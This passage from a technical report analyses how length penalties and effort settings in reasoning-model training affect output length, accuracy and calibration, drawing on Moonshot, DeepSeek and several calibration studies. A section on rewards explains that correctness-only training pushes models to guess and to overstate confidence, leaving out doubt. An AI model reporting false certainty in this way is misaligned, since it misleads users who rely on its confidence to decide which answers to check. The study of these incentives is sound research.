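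Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that models trained under a rigid token budget often cut their reasoning short on hard problems, even when they are later given a larger budget. Moonshot calls this length-overfitting and designed a method called Toggle to prevent it.

Toggle alternates between two rewards every few training steps. In one phase, the reward is correctness alone, and the model can write up to the maximum length. In the other, each question has a token budget *B*:

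$$R = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } p < \lambda \text{ or } t \le B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As before, *C* is the correctness reward, *t* is the length of the rollout and *p* is the share of the group that is correct. The budget *B* applies only once *p* reaches a threshold λ, so questions the model usually fails carry no length penalty. Moonshot sets *B* at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training, then keeps it fixed. Unlike the Kimi k1.5 penalty, this one therefore stops directly pushing responses to be shorter once they fit within the budget.

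The four rollouts used earlier show how the phases differ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the budget is the median length of the right answers, 3,000 tokens. Moonshot's algorithm subtracts the group average from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Budget phase | Unlimited phase | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, right | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
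| 3,000 tokens, right | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| 5,000 tokens, right | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2,000 tokens, wrong | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.25 |

Over a full cycle, the long correct answer still loses more reward than it gains. If each update is small, the result should be close to that of a fixed rule that gives a reward of 0.5 for correct answers that exceed the budget. Alternating may still help, because the model regularly practices using its full allowance.

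Moonshot tested Toggle on Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it shortened output by 25–30% with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, responses also got shorter on the science questions of GPQA and the general-knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, and accuracy fell slightly. This is again a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show whether Toggle's alternation works better than a fixed length penalty.

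*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion, each with Non-think, High and Max modes. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used a different length penalty and length limit for each mode, with a weaker penalty and a higher limit for Max.

DeepSeek also had to remove an accidental length penalty. Its training jobs share processors with other work, which can interrupt a rollout. If the system discarded and restarted interrupted rollouts, short responses would survive more often than long ones, and the model would learn to write less. If interruptions came once per 100,000 tokens on average, a 5,000-token response would have a 95% chance of finishing uninterrupted, and a 50,000-token response would have a 61% chance. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving each token as the model generates it and resuming interrupted rollouts from the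 last saved token.

Newer models tie the penalty more directly to the user's choice of effort. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training with an effort value from 1 to 100 in the prompt and a token penalty that falls exponentially as the value rises. In DeepSeek's paid service, the low setting corresponds to 50 and the high setting to 75. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on Reflection's 501-billion-parameter model, also describes an explicit effort input, combined with a linear length penalty.

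### How one model learns several levels

DeepSeek built the effort settings of its V4 and V4.1-Flash models in different ways. For V4, it trained separate specialist models under different length penalties, then merged them, along with specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, into a single model.

The merging method is on-policy distillation. The student, the model that will be released, writes a response of its own. At each token, a specialist acting as teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. With *N* teachers, the student minimises

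$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher } i}\right)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from a teacher's and $w_i$ is the weight given to that teacher. This objective contains no length penalty. The student learns to be brief by imitating a teacher that is already brief, so the problems that arise when GRPO rescales a penalty can affect the student only through its teachers.

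The student also needs a signal for which behaviour to produce. DeepSeek-V4 uses different response formats with and without thinking, and Max mode adds an instruction to the start of the prompt. The instruction requires "absolute maximum" effort with no shortcuts, and the model must stress-test its logic and write out every alternative it considers and every hypothesis it rejects. Max mode therefore combines behaviour learned under a weaker penalty with an explicit request for more checking.

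Moonshot seems to have taken a similar approach with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning at multiple effort levels in general, agentic and coding tasks. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an independent commentary, counts nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains and three effort levels, which Moonshot distilled into one model. Training at several effort levels doesn't necessarily involve a length penalty, since a developer could also create the levels with different token limits or different examples for the model to imitate.

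The other way is to train a single model with the effort value in its prompt and let the length penalty depend on that value. If the penalty per token varied for the same question and the model couldn't see the effort value, it would learn a compromise between the heavy and light penalties.

An exponential penalty suits this purpose. Suppose the charge per token at effort *E* is

$$c(E) = c_0\, e^{-kE}$$

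In the worked example from the section on stopping, where *P* is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited thought, the best length becomes

$$n = 1000 \ln\frac{P}{1000\,c_0} + 1000\,k\,E$$

Each extra point of effort then adds the same number of tokens. If the penalty instead fell linearly, from 0.0002 at an effort of 0 to zero at 100, raising effort from 50 to 75 would add about 700 tokens on a question with a *P* of 0.9. Raising it from 90 to 99 would add 2,300, so most of the scale would have little effect on the number of tokens.

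The next table applies an exponential charge to two questions that both have a *P* of 0.9. On the slow question, progress takes five times as many tokens. The charges are invented and fall tenfold for every 25 points of effort:

| Effort | Charge per token | Quick question | Slow question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0001 | 2,200 tokens, 80.0% | 2,900 tokens, 40.0% |
| 75 | 0.00001 | 4,500 tokens, 89.0% | 14,500 tokens, 85.0% |
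| 100 | 0.000001 | 6,800 tokens, 89.9% | 26,000 tokens, 89.5% |

An effort setting of this kind determines how heavily the model weighs each extra token against a better chance of answering correctly. Aggarwal and Welleck instead trained L1 to follow a token target. If asked for 4,500 tokens, L1 uses about that many on either question, which is far too few for the slow one. At an effort of 75, a model that responds well to the setting uses 14,500 tokens on the slow question and 4,500 on the other. The user doesn't need to know in advance which question needs more, but can't predict the bill.

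The learning algorithm can remove most of the effort setting's influence on easy questions. If it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the size of the length penalty cancels out in groups where every rollout is right, so the model would get the same push towards brevity at an effort of 50 as at 100. A developer who wants the setting to affect those questions has to skip that division, as Moonshot does in K2.5, or also control length in some other way.

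### An effort setting is not a cutoff

When an operator cuts off a trace at a limit, the model may be halfway through a calculation. A model trained on effort levels can use a shorter method from the start and finish it, but it is not guaranteed to stay under any particular length. DeepSeek uses both controls. In its own tests of V4 on reasoning and knowledge, it limited the context (the question plus everything the model writes) to 8,000 tokens in Non-think mode, 128,000 in High and 384,000 in Max.

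Stating a token limit in the prompt doesn't have the same effect as training. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B its token limit and asked it to be concise on the GPQA Diamond science questions. The median trace was about 3,740 tokens with a stated limit of 512, and 3,925 with a stated limit of 16,384. Only 1.9% of traces stayed within 512 tokens when that was the limit. The prompt shortened typical traces by 12–17%, so the general request for brevity had some effect, but the number had almost none. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which have trained effort settings, the researchers found that lower effort gives correct answers earlier mainly because the model finishes sooner.

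### Where more effort raises the score

*DeepSeek-V4* gives scores for both models in all three modes. Some of the tests cover competition mathematics (HMMT and the harder Apex), expert knowledge (GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam) and short factual questions (SimpleQA-Verified). The others test agents on software bugs, command-line work, web search and the use of many tools:

| Test | Pro: Non-think | Pro: High | Pro: Max | Flash: Non-think | Flash: High | Flash: Max |
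|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2026 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 40.8 | 91.9 | 94.8 |
| Apex | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 1.0 | 19.1 | 33.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 71.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 8.1 | 29.4 | 34.8 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 73.7 | 78.6 | 79.0 |
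| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | – | 80.4 | 83.4 | – | 53.5 | 73.2 |
| MCPAtlas (tools) | 69.4 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 69.0 |

On HMMT, going from no thinking to High raised Pro's score by 62 points, while going from High to Max added just over one. GPQA Diamond shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. But on Apex, going from High to Max added another 11 points for Pro and 14 for Flash. Accuracy should keep rising at high effort when questions need a lot of reasoning, as it does for the slow question in the invented example. Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model also gained much more from its top setting on a harder competition than on an easier one.

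Difficulty doesn't explain all the differences in the table. SimpleQA-Verified tests whether a model knows particular facts. High barely improved Pro's score on it, but Max added nearly 12 points. Longer thinking may help a model retrieve a half-remembered fact or reject a wrong answer. The Max instruction to consider every alternative may also have contributed.

High and Max differ in training penalty and context window as well as in the instruction. For Pro in Max mode on mathematics, DeepSeek used another prompt that asked for a rigorous proof along with the answer. Part of Pro's gain on Apex may therefore come from the request for a proof. Flash didn't have that prompt, so its 14-point gain is better evidence that more effort helps on harder problems.

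Among agent tasks, scores rose most on BrowseComp. Moving from High to Max raised Flash's score by nearly 20 points and raised Pro's, which was already good at High, by three. On software bugs, neither model gained more than 1.2 points from the same change, and Pro's score on MCPAtlas fell slightly.

More effort can make up for a smaller model on some tasks. Flash at Max scored higher than Pro at High on HMMT and Apex, and about the same on Humanity's Last Exam. Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for Pro, so it could write nearly four times as many tokens for roughly the same computation. But Flash still scored six points lower on Terminal-Bench and 12 points lower on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests factual recall, and more thinking can't supply a fact that the model never stored.

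These scores don't show how the length penalty affected accuracy. DeepSeek trained both thinking modes with a penalty and merged them into the same weights, so the curve has no point for the same model trained without one. Pro's small gain from High to Max on software bugs could mean that more thinking doesn't help, or equally that training left the model unable to use the extra tokens, which is the length-overfitting that Moonshot describes. Telling these explanations apart would take a second training run for comparison. DeepSeek's comment on V3.2 and Moonshot's test of Toggle come closer to such a comparison than the effort curves do, but both are developers' accounts of their own models.

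### What the tokens cost

Different models use very different numbers of tokens to reach similar scores. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* lists accuracy for four models together with average output:

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 94.5%, 30,000 tokens | 89.4%, 35,000 | 84.5%, 13,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.1%, 25,000 | 95.4%, 27,000 | 87.6%, 14,000 |
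| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0%, 15,000 | 97.3%, 16,000 | 91.9%, 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.1%, 16,000 | 92.5%, 19,000 | 82.4%, 7,000 |

Short output doesn't show that a model was trained with a length penalty. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about the same amount on all three tests. DeepSeek has said it constrained length, but Gemini's brevity could have other causes, such as greater ability or different training examples. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so comparisons between companies are approximate. The two Kimi models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of Toggle. For example, Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images before any reinforcement learning.

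Kimi (2026) launched K3 at $15 per million output tokens, so a 20,000-token response costs 30 cents. At launch, the model ran only at max effort, with low and high settings planned, and all of its published scores were for max. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp at half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.4%. Cost depends on both the number of tokens and the price per token, so this comparison doesn't show which model thought for longer.

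When a model works as an agent, users can pay for its earlier reasoning more than once. Software running K3 is supposed to send back all of the model's previous thinking at every turn, and DeepSeek-V4 keeps its reasoning throughout a conversation that involves tools. Kimi charges $0.30 per million tokens for input already stored on its servers. At that rate, rereading a 20,000-token trace over 50 further turns costs another 30 cents, as much as writing it did.

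An agent could in principle recover some of that expense by planning better and taking fewer steps. *GTAGym* (2026), a test environment of big-budget game tasks, measured accuracy and token output for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3. On the same 150 tasks, max effort did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce token output compared with high effort. The comparison is loose because each high-effort result comes from a single run and it was not designed as a controlled experiment.

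## What shorter reasoning does to calibration

A user who gets one answer from a model usually has no answer key, so the model's confidence is the main guide to whether it needs checking. Researchers measure confidence by asking the model to state a percentage, or by reading the probability it assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question. Either measure can change when reasoning gets shorter, even if accuracy doesn't.

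The studies in this section compare the calibration of reasoning and non-reasoning models, or of one model at several levels of reasoning effort. None compares a model trained with a length penalty to the same model trained without one, so they provide only indirect evidence about how length penalties affect calibration.

### Four measures

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives 90% confidence for five answers, four of which are right, and 60% for the other five, two of which are right. Model B gives 60% for all ten.

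Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The gaps are then averaged, with each bin weighted by its share of the *N* answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Model A is 10 points too confident in one bin and 20 points too confident in the other, so its ECE is 0.15, while Model B's is zero.

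The Brier score is the average of (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the confidence and *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. Log loss is the average of −ln *q* for right answers and −ln(1 − *q*) for wrong ones. The loss for a wrong answer is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and 9.2 at 99.99%, and it has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

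AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for their probes. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for the other three:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.240 |
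| Log loss | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated by ECE, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. AUROC, by contrast, doesn't measure calibration, so a model that assigned 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would score a perfect 1.

### Does thinking help?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six open reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, with non-reasoning models built on the same base models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and placed its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model scored better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC.

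The published tables list identical scores for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, in all six sets. This is presumably a copying error, and it puts six of the 36 comparisons in doubt. Without them, the count would be 27 of 30.

Better accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA, the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill and the ordinary Qwen2.5 model were almost equally accurate, at 72.7% and 71.8%, but R1-Distill had an ECE of 0.042 and Qwen2.5 had one of 0.129. Qwen2.5 put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. On another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart and still had the lower ECE.

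The ordinary model had the higher AUROC in the three exceptions, all of which involved multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues found that ordinary models tended to report 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they chose the nearest option instead. This difference separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, although both figures are far too high.

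Two other teams report that longer thinking makes models overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort and asked them to rate their confidence between 0 and 100. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash thinking budgets between zero and 24,576 tokens.

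| | Yoon and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Lacombe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | reasoning models and ordinary ones | three levels of effort | thinking budgets, including none |
| Models | open, about 32 billion parameters | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Questions | trivia, mathematics, other subjects | science, general knowledge, obscure facts | how sure experts are of a scientific claim |
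| Confidence | the model's, in its own answer | the model's, in its own answer | the experts', as the model guesses it |
| Effect of more thinking | better in 33 of 36 cases | better on average, worse on obscure facts | confidence too high |

Lacombe and colleagues had a model read statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and guess whether the scientists had marked each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. A model that guesses "very high" for a claim marked "medium" is overestimating the evidence for the claim, but it may still be quite unsure of its guess. The study did not ask the model how sure it was, so it did not measure calibration as this report uses the word.

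On that task, thinking raised the model's average estimate from 6% above the experts' level to 21.3% above it at a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar task about causes of cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. On the climate statements, accuracy went from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. These accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because the test has only 300 statements and picking the best and worst of many budgets exaggerates the swing. When the model could search the web, its accuracy rose to 88.3%, perhaps in part because the published reports print the experts' labels beside the statements.

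The results from Mei and colleagues are more directly comparable. Averaged over their tests, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although their abstract says that models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning. On the graduate science questions of GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where the extra effort raised accuracy slightly and confidence a good deal.

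They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these rose by seven points for o3-mini and two for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals average confidence, so both models became more confident in wrong answers. This is a real fault, but because the questions were selected for being always answered wrong, any rise in confidence on them increases ECE. A model that became more confident about everything would do worse on this measure even if the increase was justified for most of its answers.

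Yoon and colleagues found some of their clearest gains on trivia, which counts against one way to reconcile the studies, that thinking improves calibration where it produces evidence about the answer, as it can in a physics problem, but not where the model either recalls a fact or doesn't. The results may differ because SimpleQA is much harder than TriviaQA, and models may be able to reject a wrong answer only when they partly recall the right one. The studies also start from different amounts of thinking, and most of the benefit could come from thinking at all, with little or none left to gain between low and high effort.

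Yoon and colleagues found some evidence that calibration depends more on what a model does with its tokens than on how many it has. Calibration improved fairly steadily from the beginning to the end of a natural trace, but it didn't reliably improve when they added "Wait" to the end of finished traces to make the models continue.

### Removing the detours

The experiment closest to a length penalty is one in which Yoon and colleagues edited finished traces. They took the traces of the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill, used GPT-4.1 to remove one kind of content at a time, and had the model give its answer and confidence again after reading the edited version:

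| Trace | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No explicit reasoning about confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No exploring or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
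| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the detours did not reduce accuracy on either set of questions, but it nearly quadrupled ECE on TriviaQA. By that measure, the model was slightly worse calibrated after reading a direct argument for one answer than after no reasoning. A developer who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the detours were unnecessary.

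Deleting phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" had a more mixed effect. The model became overconfident, giving its confidence as either 95% or 65% almost every time on TriviaQA, but it mostly gave 95% when it was right, so AUROC rose. A penalty that counts words of hesitation, as Yu and colleagues' does, might likewise inflate a model's stated confidence without damaging its ability to rank its answers.

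Edited traces differ from those a length penalty produces. GPT-4.1 kept only the parts that supported the final answer, so it removed the evidence against that answer by design. A model that has learned to be short writes its own trace, and may skip the alternatives for good reason. The edits also covered only one model and two sets of factual questions. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grows with model size, so the effect could be weaker in the smaller models used in most length-penalty experiments.

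The same team also tested the reverse by showing three ordinary models a few examples of R1-Distill's meandering style. All three became better calibrated on both sets of questions. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. So changing a model's style of reasoning can change its calibration without further training.

### Finished answers and interrupted ones

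Carlon and colleagues measured confidence using the probabilities that OpenAI's gpt-oss models assigned to each answer option. They ran the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, three times per question, on 198 GPQA questions with four options and 500 MMLU-Pro questions with up to ten.

For each run at low or medium effort, they noted the length at which the model stopped thinking. They then cut the high-effort trace for the same question at that length (or used all of it, if it had already ended) and made the model answer from there. All the answers came after the same medium-effort prompt, so only the reasoning differed. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the finished shorter reasoning and the second for the high-effort reasoning cut to the same length:

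| Model, test | Shorter effort | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20b, GPQA | low | 55.9% / 41.4% | 0.878 / 0.723 | 5.73 / 1.40 |
| 20b, GPQA | medium | 64.9% / 47.5% | 0.702 / 0.725 | 5.80 / 1.75 |
| 20b, MMLU-Pro | low | 64.2% / 43.3% | 0.712 / 0.721 | 5.31 / 1.86 |
| 20b, MMLU-Pro | medium | 72.4% / 54.4% | 0.552 / 0.651 | 5.08 / 2.33 |
| 120b, GPQA | low | 65.0% / 41.4% | 0.700 / 1.014 | 8.87 / 3.35 |
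| 120b, GPQA | medium | 68.5% / 44.9% | 0.630 / 0.957 | 8.46 / 3.29 |
| 120b, MMLU-Pro | low | 75.5% / 49.2% | 0.491 / 0.812 | 6.22 / 2.97 |
| 120b, MMLU-Pro | medium | 79.1% / 54.9% | 0.419 / 0.759 | 5.62 / 3.20 |

The shorter effort settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate at the point where they stopped. The gaps were almost the same when the models wrote out their answers instead of having them read from the probabilities. The advantage comes mainly from finishing sooner. When Carlon and colleagues stopped every run at 512 tokens, they found no clear difference on questions where neither setting had finished. High effort can also be more accurate when allowed to finish.

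The Brier score is better for the finished answers in seven of the eight comparisons, clearly so in five, but log loss is better for the interrupted answers in all eight.

An invented example with four options shows how that can happen. The first model is right 75% of the time and always assigns its choice a probability of 0.97. When it is wrong, it assigns the right option 0.0001. The second model is right 55% of the time, assigns its choice 0.55, and divides the rest evenly among the other three options. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all four options, so it runs from 0 to 2. Log loss is −ln of the probability assigned to the right option.

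| | Confident model | Hesitant model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 55% |
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Log loss | 2.33 | 1.18 |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0 |

The confident model has the better Brier score because it is right more often and the penalty for each error is at most 2. Its log loss comes almost entirely from its errors, which each carry a penalty of 9.2. If it had given the right option a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.0001 in those cases, its log loss would have been 1.17, about the same as the hesitant model's. The gap in log loss between the two models therefore depends on a difference in probability that would hardly matter to many users.

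The real models were more extreme than the example. In 21% to 36% of the finished answers, the models gave the right option a probability below 0.0001, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the interrupted ones. For the larger model at medium effort, the average log loss on wrong GPQA answers was 26.9, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a trillion for the right option. Spreading the probability evenly over the four options would have scored 1.39, better than anything in the GPQA rows of the table.

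The Brier scores support the same conclusion. A model that puts all its probability on one option scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, so its average score is twice its error rate. In all eight rows, the Brier score of the finished answers is within 0.005 of twice the error rate. The finished answers therefore have better Brier scores because they are more accurate, and their probabilities carry almost no information about which of them are wrong. Carlon and colleagues don't report ECE, but for a model that is always nearly certain it would be close to the error rate, which here ranges from 21% to 44%.

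This certainty arises because a finished trace normally states its answer and the letter that follows mostly copies it, not because the reasoning is short. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in a model with 7 billion parameters. The probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 0.36, which the paper attributes to the model having already committed to an answer while reasoning. Finished high-effort traces would presumably look just as certain. A fair test of how effort affects calibration would compare finished traces at different effort levels.

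Comparing the low and medium settings gives a rough version of that test. When the models were wrong, they were more certain at medium effort than at low in all four combinations of model and test. On GPQA, the smaller model gave the right option a probability below 0.0001 in 80% of its wrong answers at low effort and 98% at medium. Mei and colleagues found a similar pattern in stated confidence, but here the wrong answers at the two settings come from partly different questions. Overall log loss was still lower at medium effort in three of the four combinations, because the models made fewer errors.

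Asking for brevity in the prompt had no consistent effect on these probabilities. Carlon and colleagues compared unfinished traces from Qwen3-14B with and without instructions that stated a token limit and asked the model to answer once it had enough evidence. At 512 tokens, these instructions worsened both the Brier score and log loss on GPQA but improved the Brier score on MMLU-Pro. At 2,048 tokens, there was no clear difference on either test.

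### No reward for honest doubt

Because a correctness reward has no term for calibration, guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining. An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" has a reward of 0.

A length penalty doesn't remove the incentive to guess. It can discourage long reasoning on a hopeless question, but a short guess and a short admission of ignorance use about the same number of tokens, and only the guess could be right. Explaining a doubt also takes tokens, so the penalty slightly favours leaving it out.

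The penalty also discourages checks that inform the user without changing the answer. Under the stopping rule, more thinking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer. Suppose a model has an answer that is 70% likely to be right and no good alternative. A 300-token check would leave it 90% sure two times in three and 30% sure otherwise. Knowing which would help a user who could look up the doubtful answers, but the model would give the same answer either way, so the check wouldn't make it more likely to be right. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the check would lower the expected reward by 0.03.

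Damani and colleagues add the missing incentive. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence *q* after its answer and subtracts the Brier score from the correctness reward *C*:

$$R = C - (q - C)^2$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, claiming 100% earns 0.20 on average and claiming 60% earns 0.36, the most possible. In general, a model that honestly reports its chance *p* expects

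$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and states that confidence would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would receive 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty is bounded.

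They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions they had removed one or both of the paragraphs that the model needed. They then tested the trained models on the same kind of question and on six other sets:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
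| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate and its AUROC is no better than chance, so it was evidently claiming almost complete certainty about everything. The comparison is slightly unfair to ordinary training, because that model never practised stating a confidence and the researchers only asked for one at the end. They conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but ECE worsened only on the other sets and improved on familiar questions, where the model became more accurate.

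RLCR lowered accuracy on familiar questions by less than a point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. On mathematics, it cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate classifier, trained to judge the ordinary model's answers, nearly matched RLCR on familiar questions with an ECE of 0.07, but it did worse on the other sets and requires running a second large model.

Damani and colleagues used no length penalty, so for now we can only calculate how one would interact with RLCR. In the example of the 300-token check, the expected reward under RLCR is 0.49 without the check and 0.57 with it. The gain of 0.08 exceeds the length penalty of 0.03, so training would now favour the check.

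Adding a calibration reward can make a model give up too early on hard questions. Suppose another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of success from 10% to 25% and add a length penalty of 0.10. Under a correctness reward, the model gains 0.15, so it should continue. Under RLCR it gains only 0.0625 − 0.01, or about 0.05, so it should stop. Because the expected reward under RLCR is *p*², where *p* is the chance of success, improving an unlikely answer earns less than it would under a correctness reward, while improving a likely one earns more. A developer who added a calibration reward to an existing length penalty might therefore have to lower the penalty per token to keep the model trying on hard questions.

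### What to expect from a length penalty

The evidence supports two opposite predictions. Arora and Zanette's penalty cut backtracking on MATH500 by about two-thirds, and Yoon and colleagues' model became overconfident when they removed backtracking, among other things, so a length penalty could make stated confidence less reliable without reducing accuracy. But Mei and colleagues found that longer thinking raised confidence in answers that stayed wrong, so a shorter trace might do less harm on questions of obscure fact.

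Alternatively, stated confidence might hardly change. If training on correctness alone has already pushed a model's stated confidence close to 100%, as in Damani and colleagues' experiment, a length penalty can't raise it much further. The model's calibration error would then change only with its accuracy. For example, the Kimi k1.5 penalty lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 18 points. If the model's stated confidence had been 100% on every answer before and after, its ECE would have risen by 18 points.

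In tests by Mei and colleagues, ECE rose almost exactly in step with falling accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and less closely for Claude. ECE alone can't show whether a model has become less accurate or worse at judging its own answers, so a study of length penalties would also need AUROC or a comparison of equally accurate models.

A trace can also help a separate reviewer judge an answer. Mei and colleagues gave finished traces to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws before giving a new confidence estimate. This improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident. A shorter trace gives the reviewer less to examine, but they also didn't test whether the reviewer would then miss important flaws or just have less padding to read.

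### Length as a warning sign

Wrong answers tend to come from longer traces than right ones. Whatever the cause, users can use trace length to help decide which answers to check, even if they ignore the model's stated confidence.

A length penalty could weaken or strengthen this signal, depending on the formula. Apart from one observed case, what follows is inferred from the rewards. Suppose that without a penalty a model's right answers take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and its wrong ones take 5,000 and 8,000. Every wrong answer is longer than every right one, so length predicts error with an AUROC of 1. Now suppose a length penalty on all answers, right or wrong, trains the model to give up early on its hardest question. The right answers now take 800, 1,200 and 1,500 tokens, and the wrong ones take 300 and 3,000. The AUROC falls to 0.5, so length no longer helps to identify errors.

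A hard cutoff would make length a weaker sign of error in a different way, by bringing long right answers and long wrong ones closer to the same limit. A penalty on right answers alone, like Arora and Zanette's, should weaken that sign less, because it doesn't discourage long reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. In He and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, the gap in length between right and wrong answers widened even though the penalty applied to every answer. Length would have become a better warning of error there, but only because the model used more and more tokens on wrong answers.

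## Consistency, hallucination and whether short reasoning still explains the answer

Developers usually apply length penalties while training models on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. But people use these models for many other tasks, and may read the reasoning trace to learn why a model gave its answer. A shorter trace could leave out the real reason, and the extra training could change answers on subjects the developer never tested.

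### Predicting the next answer

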